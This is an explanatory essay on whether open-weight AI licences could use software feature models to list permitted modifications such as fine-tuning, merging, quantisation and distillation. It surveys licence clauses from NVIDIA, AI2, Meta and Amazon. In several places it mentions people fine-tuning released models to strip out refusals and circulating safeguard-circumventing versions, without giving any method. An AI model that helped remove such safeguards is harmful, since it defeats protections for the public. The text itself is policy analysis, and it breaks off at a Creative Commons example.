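# Can an open-weight licence list the modifications it permits? Feature models and the limits of specifying fine-tuning risk

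## What is a feature model, and why apply one to an open-weight release?

A feature model is a formal description of which combinations of options make a valid product. Software engineers have used feature models since 1990 to keep track of families of related programs, in which each customer gets a different mix of the same parts. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence allows them to do with it. Developers of open-weight models might have a use for feature models because of a practical difficulty they face on the day of release.

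Suppose a company trains a chat model and publishes its weights. It wants hospitals to adapt the model for medical note-taking, volunteers to adapt it to a language with few speakers, and hobbyists to shrink it to run on a laptop. It does not want anyone to train the refusals out of the model or merge it with another model that has none. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company has only the text of its licence to distinguish the versions it wants from those it does not. Could the licence list the permitted versions precisely enough for a computer to check a proposed version against the list? A feature model is an obvious candidate for the format.

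### What people do with released weights

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, the company runs the model on its own machines and lets customers send requests to it and sometimes adapt it there. An open-weight release ends that control. A hosting site can take the files down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made or force those people to install a corrected version.

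Open-weight is also different from open source. Most AI developers do not release their training code and data. Open-source software also normally comes with a permissive licence that places few conditions on people who modify it. Bengio and colleagues note that most people do not count Meta's Llama models as open source because their licence conditions are restrictive. A licence that allowed only some modifications would fall outside open source for the same reason.

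The most important modification is fine-tuning, which changes a released model's weights by training it further on new data. The hospital uses it to make its note-taker. Fine-tuning is also a common way to damage a model's safeguards, which are whatever the developer trained into the weights or added around them to make the model refuse or avoid harmful output. Bengio and colleagues describe malicious users who fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or undo the developer's earlier safety training. A common measure of the damage is the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

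Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead takes less. The adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed, that changes the model's behaviour when added to it. Where the model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million, the adapter might have two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which multiply out to a table of the original shape. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. People often share adapters as small files, without the model they belong to.

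Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. It needs no training data and little computing power, but simple averaging works only between models with the same internal layout, which in practice often means versions of one released model. Quantisation stores weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first. The second model may contain none of the first model's weights, so whether it is a version of the original is debatable.

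A model made by changing or combining the weights of a released model is usually called a derivative. Some licences also count models trained on the released model's outputs.

People stack these steps. Someone fine-tunes a model, someone else merges the result with a third person's version, and a fourth person quantises the merged model and uploads it. A licence that permits or forbids each step separately may miss part of the risk, because the steps can interact. The interaction is the part of the combined effect that the separate effects do not predict. In an invented example, a released model has a harmful-response rate of 2%, a certain fine-tuning raises it to 5%, and a certain quantisation raises it to 4%. If the two effects added up, the model with both changes would have a rate of 7%. If a test finds 15%, the interaction is 8 percentage points. Whether real modifications behave this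 way is an empirical question, but because they might, the licence has to list combinations of modifications.

An open-weight licence lets other people run, copy, change and pass on a model's weights if they accept the developer's terms. Many developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses of the model and may or may not be part of the licence. Such a policy governs how people use the model but doesn't describe what they may turn it into, which most current licences cover in a few general words.

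### Where feature models come from

Kang, Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced the feature model in *Feature-Oriented Domain Analysis (FODA) Feasibility Study* (1990) to make software easier to reuse. If a team knows what all programs of a certain kind have in common and where they differ, it can build the common part once and treat the differences as choices. Their main example was window managers, the programs that move and resize windows on a screen, but they explained the notation with a car.

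Every car in their diagram has horsepower and a transmission, which is either manual or automatic. Air conditioning is optional. The rule that air conditioning requires more than 100 horsepower does not fit into the hierarchy of parts, so they wrote it beside the diagram. That rule contains a number, whereas most of the later literature uses only yes-or-no values. Their notation could also record the reason for a choice, such as the better fuel efficiency of a manual transmission.

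Kang and colleagues defined a feature as a "prominent or distinctive user-visible aspect, quality, or characteristic" of a system. A licence needs a plainer definition, so here a feature is a named option that a variant of a product either has or lacks. A feature model is a tree of features with rules that determine which combinations are valid. Feature models are the best-known form of variability modelling, a family of methods for describing how the variants of a product differ. Engineers also use them for physical goods such as furniture and cars, according to the preface of the open-access textbook *Feature Models*.

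The diagram in the 1990 study makes manual and automatic transmission alternatives, so a buyer cannot have both. A footnote reports that, as the study went to press, a manufacturer announced a car that had both. Kang and colleagues treated this as a common way for features to evolve. An outdated description does little harm, because somebody can redraw the diagram. An outdated licence that lists permitted modifications does more, because a harmless technique that appears after the licence stays forbidden until the developer issues a new list.

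The *Feature-Oriented Domain Analysis (FODA) Feasibility Study* treats a feature model as a description that helps users and developers communicate, by showing users what they can choose and developers what to leave adjustable. It does not cover legal questions, but some of its advice also applies to licences. It recommends checking a finished model against at least one system that the analysts did not use to build it. Someone drafting a licence could likewise check whether the feature tree can describe a popular derivative that played no part in the drafting.

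### The notation and the formula

The tree starts from a root, which stands for the product itself, and every other feature hangs from a parent. *Automated analysis of feature models*, by Galindo, Benavides and colleagues, lists the elements that most notations share. A mandatory feature appears in every product that contains its parent. An optional feature may or may not appear when its parent does. Features can also form a group under one parent. A product that contains the parent must contain exactly one member of an alternative group, or at least one member of an or-group. Two kinds of rule connect features in different branches. "A requires B" means that any product with A also has B, and "A excludes B" means that no product has both.

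"Mandatory" is relative to the parent. If a feature is mandatory under an optional parent, products without the parent do not have it either.

A configuration is a choice of features, and it is valid if it breaks no rule of the feature model, including the rules implied by the shape of the tree. In *Feature Models, Grammars, and Propositional Formulas* (2005), Batory showed how to write the tree and the extra rules as a single propositional formula, which combines yes-or-no variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Each feature becomes a variable, true if the product has it and false if not. The valid configurations are the assignments of true and false that make the whole formula true. Batory credited Mannion with first linking product families to formulas, and extended the work by covering the whole notation and connecting it with existing logic software.

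The table follows the version in Mendonca, Wąsowski and Czarnecki, in *SAT-based Analysis of Feature Models is Easy*, which is the cleanest.

| Element of the feature model | Formula |
|---|---|
| r is the root | r |
| o is an optional child of p | o → p |
| m is a mandatory child of p | (m → p) ∧ (p → m) |
| g1 … gn are an "at least one" group under p | (each g → p) ∧ (p → (g1 ∨ … ∨ gn)) |
| g1 … gn are an "exactly one" group under p | (each g → p) ∧ (p → 1-of-n(g1, …, gn)) |
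| a requires b | a → b |
| a excludes b | a → ¬b |

The formula for the model joins all the pieces with "and". The shorthand 1-of-n means that at least one member is true and no two are true together.

A feature model can include rules more complex than "requires" and "excludes". Batory found these two too simple for his own product families, where a feature often needed one of several combinations of other features, and he argued for allowing any propositional formula as a rule. Very large real systems, such as the Linux kernel, also need this. In a licence, a developer might allow a merged model only if either both parents come from its own catalogue or one does and the other is an unmodified public release. That is a single rule containing an "or", and it can be added directly to the formula.

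### The mobile phone, counted

The standard example of a feature model is the family of mobile phones in *Automated analysis of feature models 20 years later* (Benavides Cuevas, Segura Rueda and Ruiz Cortés, 2010).

```
Mobile phone
├── Calls (mandatory)
├── Screen (mandatory), exactly one of:
│     ├── Basic
│     ├── Colour
│     └── High resolution
├── GPS (optional)
└── Media (optional), at least one of:
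      ├── Camera
      └── MP3 player

Rules:  Camera requires High resolution
        GPS excludes Basic
```

With the table above, the diagram turns into this formula:

```
Phone
∧ (Calls → Phone) ∧ (Phone → Calls)
∧ (Screen → Phone) ∧ (Phone → Screen)
∧ (GPS → Phone) ∧ (Media → Phone)
∧ (Basic → Screen) ∧ (Colour → Screen) ∧ (HighRes → Screen)
∧ (Screen → (Basic ∨ Colour ∨ HighRes))
∧ ¬(Basic ∧ Colour) ∧ ¬(Basic ∧ HighRes) ∧ ¬(Colour ∧ HighRes)
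∧ (Camera → Media) ∧ (MP3 → Media) ∧ (Media → (Camera ∨ MP3))
∧ (Camera → HighRes)
∧ (GPS → ¬Basic)
```

The ten features, counting the root, can each be present or absent, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Almost all of these are invalid, such as those with a camera but no phone. The tree alone allows 24. Calls and a screen are mandatory, so they add no choices. There are three options for the type of screen, two for GPS (in or out), and four for media (absent, camera only, MP3 only, or both), and 3 × 2 × 4 = 24.

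The two rules then remove some of these. It is easiest to count what remains by type of screen.

| Screen | GPS options | Media options | Valid products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 (no GPS) | 2 (none, MP3) | 2 |
| Colour | 2 | 2 (none, MP3) | 4 |
| High resolution | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | | 14 |

Counting the excluded products gives the same answer. The camera rule removes the 8 products that have a camera and a basic or colour screen. The GPS rule removes the 4 that have GPS and a basic screen. Two products break both rules, so together the rules remove 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 of the 24 products and leave 14, all of which Galindo and colleagues list.

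Small errors in the logic change the list of products. Batory defines his operator for alternative groups as "at most one" of the members. Taken literally, this allows phones whose screen has no type, which raises the total to 18. Exclusive-or, the logical operator for "one or the other but not both", can cause a different error. *Feature Diagrams and Logics*, by Czarnecki and Wąsowski, uses it correctly for a car's transmission, where the group has two members. But a chain of exclusive-ors over three members is also true when all three are true. Applied to the screens, it would allow four phones whose screens are basic, colour and high-resolution at once, and the total would again be 18. The English word "or" can be ambiguous too, but a formula has one meaning, and counting its products is a quick way to check whether that meaning is the intended one.

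### Questions a program can settle

A feature model is useful because a list of combinations grows much faster than a tree. A printed list would do for a family of fourteen phones, but ten independent optional modifications give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, while the tree gains only one line for each modification. Nobody can read a million combinations, so engineers who write feature models use a program to answer questions about them. Benavides Cuevas and colleagues collected thirty operations of this kind, a handful of which would matter to a licence.

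The simplest question is whether a given configuration is valid. Sailaja (2012) gives two example phones in *Automated Analysis of Feature Models 20 Years Later, a Literature Review*, a set of slides on the 2010 review. One has a colour screen and an MP3 player but is invalid because it lacks the mandatory Calls feature. The other has calls, a high-resolution screen and GPS, and is valid. The program checks a configuration by substituting true or false for each feature in the formula and evaluating it.

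A more useful variant deals with unfinished choices. Suppose a customer has chosen the camera, rejected both GPS and the high-resolution screen, and not yet decided on the rest. No valid phone fits those choices, because the camera requires the high-resolution screen. If the customer rejects only GPS, valid phones remain. Similarly, a developer who has already fine-tuned a model might want to know, before paying for more work, whether further changes could still lead to a version the licence permits.

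Batory built a tool that uses Boolean constraint propagation to work out the consequences of each choice as the user makes it. The program rewrites the formula as a set of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. When all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Say the user picks the camera. "Camera requires high resolution" becomes the clause "no camera, or high resolution"; its first half is now false, so the phone must have a high-resolution screen. A phone has only one type of screen, so basic and colour are ruled out. The camera's parent feature, Media, is selected. GPS and the MP3 player remain optional, which leaves four of the fourteen possible phones. The program records which clause forced each step, so it can also show why an option has been ruled out. Applied to a licence, the same record would show which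 rule forbids a given modification.

Propagation alone does not settle every case. When no more values are forced, a satisfiability solver (a program that looks for an assignment that makes a formula true) picks a value for an unassigned variable and propagates again. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the other value. If every branch ends in contradiction, the formula has no solution.

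This is enough to find mistakes in the model itself. If the formula has no solution, the model is void, meaning that its rules contradict each other and it describes no product. To check whether a feature can ever be selected, the program adds "this feature is true" to the formula and looks for a solution. If there is none, the feature is dead. Adding "this feature is false" instead tests whether every product has the feature.

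Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose someone adds a rule to the phone model that calls require GPS, perhaps so that emergency services can find the caller. Every phone has calls, so every phone now has GPS, although the diagram still shows GPS as optional. The literature calls this a false optional feature. GPS excludes the basic screen, so the basic screen is now dead, meaning that no phone can have it, even though the diagram still lists it as one of three choices under Screen. The rule cuts the family from fourteen phones to six. In a licence, a dead feature would be a modification that the text appears to permit but that nobody could lawfully make.

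Batory also let a model's author write tests in advance. The author states that certain features should or should not be compatible, and the solver checks this after each change to the model. Batory noted that such tests cannot prove a model correct, but they make it possible to check far more cases than a person would by hand. A solver also cannot determine whether the author should have wanted those combinations.

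Licences go through versions, so a further question is what an edit has done. The terms in Sailaja are these. A new model is a generalisation of the old one if it keeps all the old products and adds some, a specialisation if its products are a subset of the old ones, and a refactoring if it has a different structure and the same products. The solver needs two searches to tell which. It looks for a configuration that the new formula accepts and the old one rejects, and then for one that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects. (If the new version introduces a feature, the comparison has to treat that feature as absent from every old product.)

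Deleting the rule that GPS excludes the basic screen is a generalisation, which raises the number of allowed phones from fourteen to sixteen. Replacing it with a rule that GPS requires high resolution is a specialisation, which lowers the number from fourteen to twelve. Replacing the original rule with one that GPS excludes the colour screen removes two phones from the list and adds two others, so the total stays at fourteen. The solver's two searches detect the change immediately, and each returns a phone that was added or removed as evidence. People who have built products under version 1 of a licence would want this comparison with version 2.

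Refactoring also needs some care because, as Czarnecki and Wąsowski point out, many different diagrams can describe the same set of products. A car and its mandatory body always occur together, so logically either could be the parent of the other, and only human judgement places the body under the car. Similarly, two drafts of a licence could look quite different yet permit the same versions. A solver can establish that the drafts are equivalent, but not which one a reader will understand.

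### Why this is usually fast

In principle, these checks could take impractically long. Satisfiability was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, and the worst-case time for every known method grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Even a random formula can be hard. Mendonca and colleagues gave a modern solver one with 300 variables and 1,275 clauses, and it had not finished after an hour.

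They then asked whether feature models ever produce formulas like that. They measured how about 20 published models, with between 11 and 287 features, were built, then generated much larger models with deliberately harder rules. Random formulas are hardest to solve near the density of rules at which about half of them have a solution, so the researchers first generated 52,500 models to find that point for feature models. They then timed the solver on both sides of it, using 1,000 models with 10,000 features each and 30% of the features involved in extra rules. The solver did not slow down near that point. The median check never took more than 42 milliseconds, and the slowest took less than 400.

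The tree seems to be the reason. A well-formed tree without extra rules always has at least one valid product, and a solver finds one in time proportional to the number of features. Extra rules could make the problem hard, but by the time they were dense enough to be difficult on their own, the rules and tree together were already contradictory, and the solver detected this quickly.

Mendonca and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits. It covers models that resemble the published ones, and it is unclear how well those represent industrial practice. The notation can express any propositional formula, so a determined author could write an intractable feature model, for instance by hanging every feature directly from the root. The result also does not extend to counting, because satisfiability solvers are good at finding one solution but bad at counting them all. Programs usually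 count solutions with a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of all the solutions. Getting the count from the graph is easy, but building the graph is difficult, and in 2009 it was feasible for models of up to about 2,000 features.

None of these limits would matter for a licence, because a list of permitted modifications would probably have a few dozen features. At that size, validity checks, comparisons between versions and normally even exact counts take moments. A better reason for caution is that, although the mathematics is sound, its use outside research is less well established. Galindo and colleagues surveyed 423 papers on feature-model analysis and found industrial evidence lacking for most applications.

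### A closed list that a machine can check

A feature model would appeal to a licence drafter because it works as a closed list, which permits what is on it and forbids everything else. The fourteen phones are the whole family, so nobody has to foresee the phone with a camera and a basic screen in order to rule it out. An acceptable use policy names what is forbidden and permits the rest, so its author has to think of each abuse beforehand. The author of a closed list has to think of each legitimate version instead, and missing one inconveniences an honest user rather than letting a harmful version through.

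A closed list can also be written in ordinary prose, but as exceptions accumulate it becomes hard to tell what the list permits, whether two clauses conflict, or what last month's amendment changed. With a feature model, a program can calculate the answers. A hospital's engineers could describe the version they plan to make (an adapter, a certain kind of training data, 4-bit quantisation, no merging), submit the description, and learn in a fraction of a second whether the developer allows it and, if not, which rule forbids it. They and the developer would get the same answer. The program checks only the description, so the answer is only as accurate as the engineers' account of their work.

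The formula covers only the features it names, so it does not fully supply the closure by itself. When a user of Batory's tool finishes a specification, the tool treats every feature the user has not chosen as absent. This is safe because the product consists only of parts from the catalogue. Someone with a set of weights is not limited to a catalogue, and may apply a technique that did not exist when the developer drew the tree. The formula has no variable for that technique, so it gives the same result whether or not they used it. The licence therefore needs a sentence in ordinary language beside the feature model, stating that the permission covers only valid configurations and that a derivative with any modification the feature model does not name is not a valid configuration.

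## What do open-weight licences say about modification today?

A closed list of permitted modifications would be new. Most widely used open-weight licences permit every modification. Most of the others do too, but forbid certain uses of the modified model. A few forbid weakening a model's safeguards by any technique. NVIDIA had such a clause in its open-model licence in 2025, but left it out of the replacement it published in April 2026.

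### The 500 most-downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 models with the most downloads as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. It classes 307 of them (61.4%) as having permissive licences, which require little more than keeping certain notices. Apache 2.0 accounts for 223 of these and MIT for 63. Both are ordinary software licences that don't mention weights or fine-tuning. Another 75 of the 500 had no explicit licence.

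Only 106 models (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy. In 89 cases the policy was part of the licence, as it is for Meta's Llama models. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

Both percentages depend on how Chae and colleagues counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but the researchers left it out because neither the licences nor the model cards (the pages that describe each model) refer to it. Counting it would raise the share with a policy to 40.4%. The permissive total includes ten models under NVIDIA's licence, and in January 2026 the current version of that licence still had its guardrail clause. Without those ten, the permissive share is only slightly lower, at 59.4%.

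### What the clauses restrict

The most common restrictions in open-weight licences are on how the model is used. Chae and colleagues compare the policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five forbid using the model to harm others, infringe their rights, break the law or deceive. The policies differ on other uses. DeepSeek's restricts military use, Gemma's restricts sexually explicit material, and Stable Diffusion's places some restrictions on medical and legal uses. If a policy covers only use, removing all of a model's refusals does not breach it, but using the modified model for a forbidden purpose does.

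Other clauses restrict the user. Amazon released an open-weight coding model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, a company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate contract once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. The threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue, so a large firm with a small hosting business would exceed it. Liquid AI's *LFM License* has a $10 million threshold but exempts non-profits doing non-commercial work or research. These clauses protect the developer's income. Liquid AI even lets people keep their fine-tuned versions private.

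Redistribution clauses specify what must accompany a copy. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a changed version to include the licence and mark the files they changed. OpenRAIL licences ("RAIL" stands for "responsible AI licence"), including Stable Diffusion's, go further. People can release a derivative under their own terms, but those terms must repeat the original restrictions on use.

Clauses about safeguards come closer to restricting modification itself. KIberblick reports that Ergo's acceptable use policy forbids people to deliberately circumvent the model's safeguards. Versions that circumvented them were circulating on Hugging Face the day after the release, and anyone who uses one breaches the licence. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, a news article that summarises Amazon's licence FAQ, adds that customers may fine-tune the model's safety behaviour for purposes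 such as content moderation. So whether Amazon permits a change depends on its purpose. Two people could fine-tune Ergo on the same collection of abusive messages, one to build a filter and the other to remove the refusals, and only the second would break the rule. KBY Technologies considers the rule "a statement of intent more than a control", because Amazon cannot see what people do with the weights on their own servers.

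Hardly any licence restricts a modification by name, though Meta's did for a while. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama and its derivatives. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced this ban with a requirement that anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it begin its name with "Llama". The ban restricted distillation, and a feature model could express it directly because a derivative either involved that technique or did not. A feature model could not directly express a restriction based on purpose or the licensee's revenue.

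### What counts as a derivative

A licence that lists permitted derivatives must define "derivative", and current definitions disagree most about distillation. In its 2024 and 2025 licences, NVIDIA defined a "Derivative Model" as any modification to the model, any work based on it, and any other derivative work. That plainly covers fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. The next sentence excludes outputs, but a model distilled from the original is not an output and might still be a work "based on" it.

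NVIDIA's own drafting suggests that the definition of a derivative does not cover models trained on outputs. The 2025 versions of the licence for its Cosmos models add a rule that anyone who trains an AI model on the outputs must display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". NVIDIA would hardly have needed a separate rule if such a model already counted as a derivative.

The OpenRAIL-M licence, which the BigScience research project published in 2022, can treat a model trained on another model's output as a derivative. The *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has nearly the same wording. It counts as a derivative any model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations, or output of the Model", provided the aim is to make the new model perform similarly to the original. The licence names distillation and training on synthetic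 data as examples. A student who copies a chat model's general abilities into a smaller one has made a derivative. A hospital probably hasn't made one if it has the chat model invent 10,000 patient letters and trains a small program on them to sort incoming mail, because the program isn't meant to perform like the chat model.

NVIDIA's 2026 agreement takes its definition of a derivative from Apache 2.0, which requires a work based on the original whose changes "represent, as a whole, an original work of authorship". This suits software, where a person writes the changes, better than it suits weights. Chae and colleagues note that copyright requires human authorship and that there is no settled precedent on whether weights qualify. Someone who quantises a model runs a conversion program and adds almost nothing original, so the result may be a copy rather than a derivative. Apache's definition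 also excludes works that "remain separable from" the original, which may exclude LoRA adapters.

Whether a modified model counts as a derivative matters little under a permissive licence, because the developer permits copies and derivatives alike, but it would matter a great deal under a closed list. If the licence restricts only derivatives, the list may not cover adapters and quantised copies, two of the most common modifications, because they are arguably not derivatives. Chae and colleagues have drafted a revised version of Apache 2.0 for models that fixes half of this problem. They delete the originality test and name fine-tuning, adaptation and merging as examples of what makes a derivative, but they keep the exclusion for separable works, so the doubt about adapters remains.

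| Licence | Fine-tuned or merged weights | A model trained on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2024 and 2025 | Derivative | Probably not a derivative; credit rule for Cosmos |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | Derivative if the changes are an original work | No mention |
| OpenRAIL-M and ImpACT | Derivative | Derivative if the aim is similar performance |
| Llama 3.1 and later | No definition, so copyright law decides | Name must begin with "Llama" |
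| Ergo, as KIberblick describes it | Users may make, share and sell them | No rule |
| Draft by Chae and colleagues | Derivative unless separable from the original | Name must begin with the original's name |

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA's Open Model License of 14 June 2024 has no rule about safeguards. It encourages users to meet the ethical requirements of their industry, address unintended bias and tell people about a product's limitations, and it prohibits only unlawful uses. Users own the derivatives they make and may attach different terms to them.

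By 28 April 2025 NVIDIA had added a condition to its licence that automatically ends a user's rights if the user bypasses, disables, circumvents or reduces the efficacy of any "technical limitation, safety guardrail or associated safety guardrail hyperparameter" in the model. (A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses, not a weight that the model learns.) The condition also covers encryption, security, copy protection and authentication. NVIDIA also made its separate Trustworthy AI terms compulsory.

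This clause restricts an effect, regardless of the technique or the user's intention. Fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful responses even when the training data is harmless. If the harmful-response rate of the hospital's note-taker rises from 2% to 5% as a side effect, the hospital has reduced the efficacy of a guardrail, assuming that refusals trained into the weights count as one. The clause sets no minimum, so a rise to 2.1% would be enough. The hospital would lose its rights without warning or time to repair the model, and might never find out. The term "technical limitation" is broader still and, read literally, could cover extending the length of text that a model can process.

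On 24 October 2025 NVIDIA softened the clause. It put the whole list under one defined term, "Guardrail", and ended the user's rights only if the user had removed or weakened a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". In a feature model this is a "requires" rule, because weakening a guardrail requires a substitute. The rule is logically well formed, but a program could not apply it until somebody had decided whether a guardrail was weaker and whether the substitute was good enough, and the licence provides no test for either.

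The two conditions on the substitute can also conflict. The hospital's note-taker has to describe overdoses and injuries that the original model might refuse to discuss. A guardrail appropriate for a hospital would allow those descriptions, so it might not be substantially similar to the one it replaced. The October version was still an improvement for honest users. They could now replace a built-in safeguard with, for example, a filter that checks the model's answers, and have an argument for keeping the licence.

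Five months later, on 2 April, NVIDIA (2026) released a new text, the Open Model Agreement, which drops the clause and doesn't mention guardrails or the Trustworthy AI terms. NVIDIA could revoke the old licence or update it to comply with new laws. The new one gives NVIDIA no right to update the terms and is irrevocable, except that it ends if the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the work. It also drops the credit rule for Cosmos.

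NVIDIA does not explain the change in the agreement. Much of the wording is identical to Apache 2.0, so one plausible motive is that corporate lawyers already know how to read Apache 2.0, whereas each would have had to decide what "substantially similar" meant. In under two years, NVIDIA went from no clause to a strict one, then to a lenient one, and back to none.

The April 2025 version permits fewer derivatives than the 2024 version, and each version since then permits more than the one before it. But a solver could not have listed the derivatives whose status changed, because the clause identifies them by what happened to their safeguards rather than by a feature in a description.

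### Licences graded by risk

AI2 tried a different approach with its ImpACT licences, whose current texts took effect in January 2024. AI2 explains in its summary that it assigns each model or dataset it releases a risk level of low, medium or high, which determines the licence. At every level, people may use what AI2 has released and make derivatives for themselves, subject to a list of restrictions on use, but what they may share depends on the level.

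| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original, make derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the original | Yes | No | No |
| Share derivatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on a derivative before release | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

The report is the most original part. Before releasing a derivative, its maker tells AI2 what it is for, on a short web form or in some equivalent way, and AI2 may publish the answer. AI2 expected the form to take a few minutes and relied on people to fill it in honestly. To encourage honesty, the licence provides that anyone who sues another person on the basis of what that person reported loses their own licence. AI2 also gives users more time than NVIDIA does to fix a breach. It can end the licence only if a user has not fixed the breach within 30 days of a written notice. If the breach concerned a forbidden use, AI2 may then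 publicly name the offender.

Ownership of derivatives also depends on the model's risk level. People own the derivatives they make from a low-risk model, but under AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), AI2 keeps all rights in those made from a high-risk model.

At the medium level, people may share a derivative but not the original. Light fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights, so a user could train a medium-risk model for a minute and share what is almost the original. The low-risk and high-risk texts both forbid indirect circumvention of their terms, and a lawyer would presumably object on those grounds. But distinguishing a derivative from the original requires a minimum amount of change, and AI2 did not set one.

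ImpACT has a more basic limit as a precedent because AI2 graded the risk of the original model, not of the modification. Someone who quantises a medium-risk model and someone who trains it to answer every harmful request have both made a derivative of a medium-risk model, so they have the same right to share their versions, subject to the same restrictions on use.

AI2 planned to use the licences first for its main project, the OLMo family of language models, but gave up on graded terms for OLMo within months of writing them. It released OLMo's weights under Apache 2.0 in February 2024 and kept that licence for later versions. In April 2024 it also moved Dolma, the dataset it had built to train OLMo, from the medium-risk licence to a standard open-data licence.

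### Should a licence restrict anything?

NVIDIA and AI2 both ended up with permissive terms, but Chae and colleagues think developers should make their licences more restrictive. They see a contradiction when a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and then publishes a separate policy against high-risk uses, as Alibaba does with most Qwen models. Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights to use and modify the licensed work, and the developer is trying to withdraw some of those rights through the policy. Chae and colleagues expect the licence to prevail, so developers who want the restrictions to count have to put them in the licence.

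The draft licence attaches Meta's Llama 4 acceptable use policy to a revised Apache 2.0. The developer can end the licence immediately for a material breach, and anyone who distributes a derivative must state on its model card that they changed the model. Its drafters also want standard templates for acceptable use policies, to replace the different ones that companies now write.

The Open Source Initiative maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of endeavour. An approved licence therefore cannot ban military use, for example. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) requires the freedom to modify a system for any purpose, including to change its output, so a licence that permitted only a closed list of modifications would not meet it.

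The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) agrees with Chae and colleagues that nobody designed Apache 2.0 or MIT for machine-learning models, but draws the opposite conclusion. It criticises the "community licences" that companies write for open weights because they exclude groups of users or uses. OpenMDW (short for "open model, data and weights") therefore gives one permissive grant that covers everything in a release. *The Model License*, another short text written for weights, similarly permits everything that would otherwise infringe the licensor's intellectual property. Licences like these fix the mismatch with software terms, but they give the developer no grounds under the licence to object when somebody uses the model for a dangerous purpose, which is the gap that Chae and colleagues want to close.

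Permissive terms also make models easier to combine, because anyone who merges or distils models has to obey the terms of every model they started from. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models DeepSeek built them on. Closed lists would make combining models harder, because a merged model would have to be on the list of each of its parent models, and each additional parent could only shrink the set of permitted models. Standard templates would help, since identical terms don't conflict, but so far each company has preferred its own terms.

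Chae and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anybody. They reply that the readers of a model licence are developers, who understand far more than ordinary consumers, and that companies which do not regulate themselves may get stricter rules from governments. The second objection is that restrictions discourage research by creating legal uncertainty. They reply that explicit rules reduce uncertainty. That is true of some rules, but a researcher who fine-tuned a model under NVIDIA's explicit guardrail clause had more to worry about than one working under Apache 2.0.

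Neither camp can point to data on the central question of whether models with restrictive licences are misused less. Chae and colleagues leave this to future work. They suggest tracking misuse rates over time across models with stronger and weaker governance, but warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish. It is also unclear whether restrictive clauses bind anyone in practice.

Companies do not divide neatly between the camps either. Amazon and Meta both worked with the Linux Foundation on OpenMDW. Seventeen months after the foundation's article, Amazon (2026) promoted Ergo by telling customers that open weights put them in control and let them customise the model with their own data. Yet it released Ergo under its own licence, which sets a revenue threshold and prohibits circumventing safeguards.

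### How close anyone has come to a list

None of these licences contains a closed list of permitted modifications. The exception in the Llama 2 licence comes closest. Meta forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve any language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives, which amounts to a closed list with one entry that covers only one technique.

Work on model documentation has gone further than licensing in listing kinds of modification. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card", a form on which developers disclose where a model came from and how they tested it. It has boxes for continued pretraining, merging (with a space for the method), changes to the architecture, distillation, synthetic training data and several kinds of alignment training. They suggest storing the answers in a machine-readable format. They also advise developers to retest a model's safety after any fine-tuning,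 because safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives.

Many of these boxes could serve as features in a feature model, although the form has no box for quantisation. But the card only records what somebody did, so a licence would have to state which combinations of ticked boxes the original developer accepts.

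## What would a licence that lists the permitted modifications look like?

Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes standard licences for text, music and images, already offers its licences as a small feature model, though it doesn't use that term. Its *3.3 License Types* describes four elements. Attribution (BY) requires people who reuse a work to credit its creator. NonCommercial (NC) prohibits uses intended mainly for commercial advantage or payment. NoDerivatives (ND) prohibits sharing adapted versions, while ShareAlike (SA) allows it only under the same or a compatible licence.

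```
Creative Commons licence
├── Attribution (mandatory)
├── NonCommercial (optional)
├── NoDerivatives (optional)
└── ShareAlike (optional)

Rule:  NoDerivatives excludes ShareAlike
```

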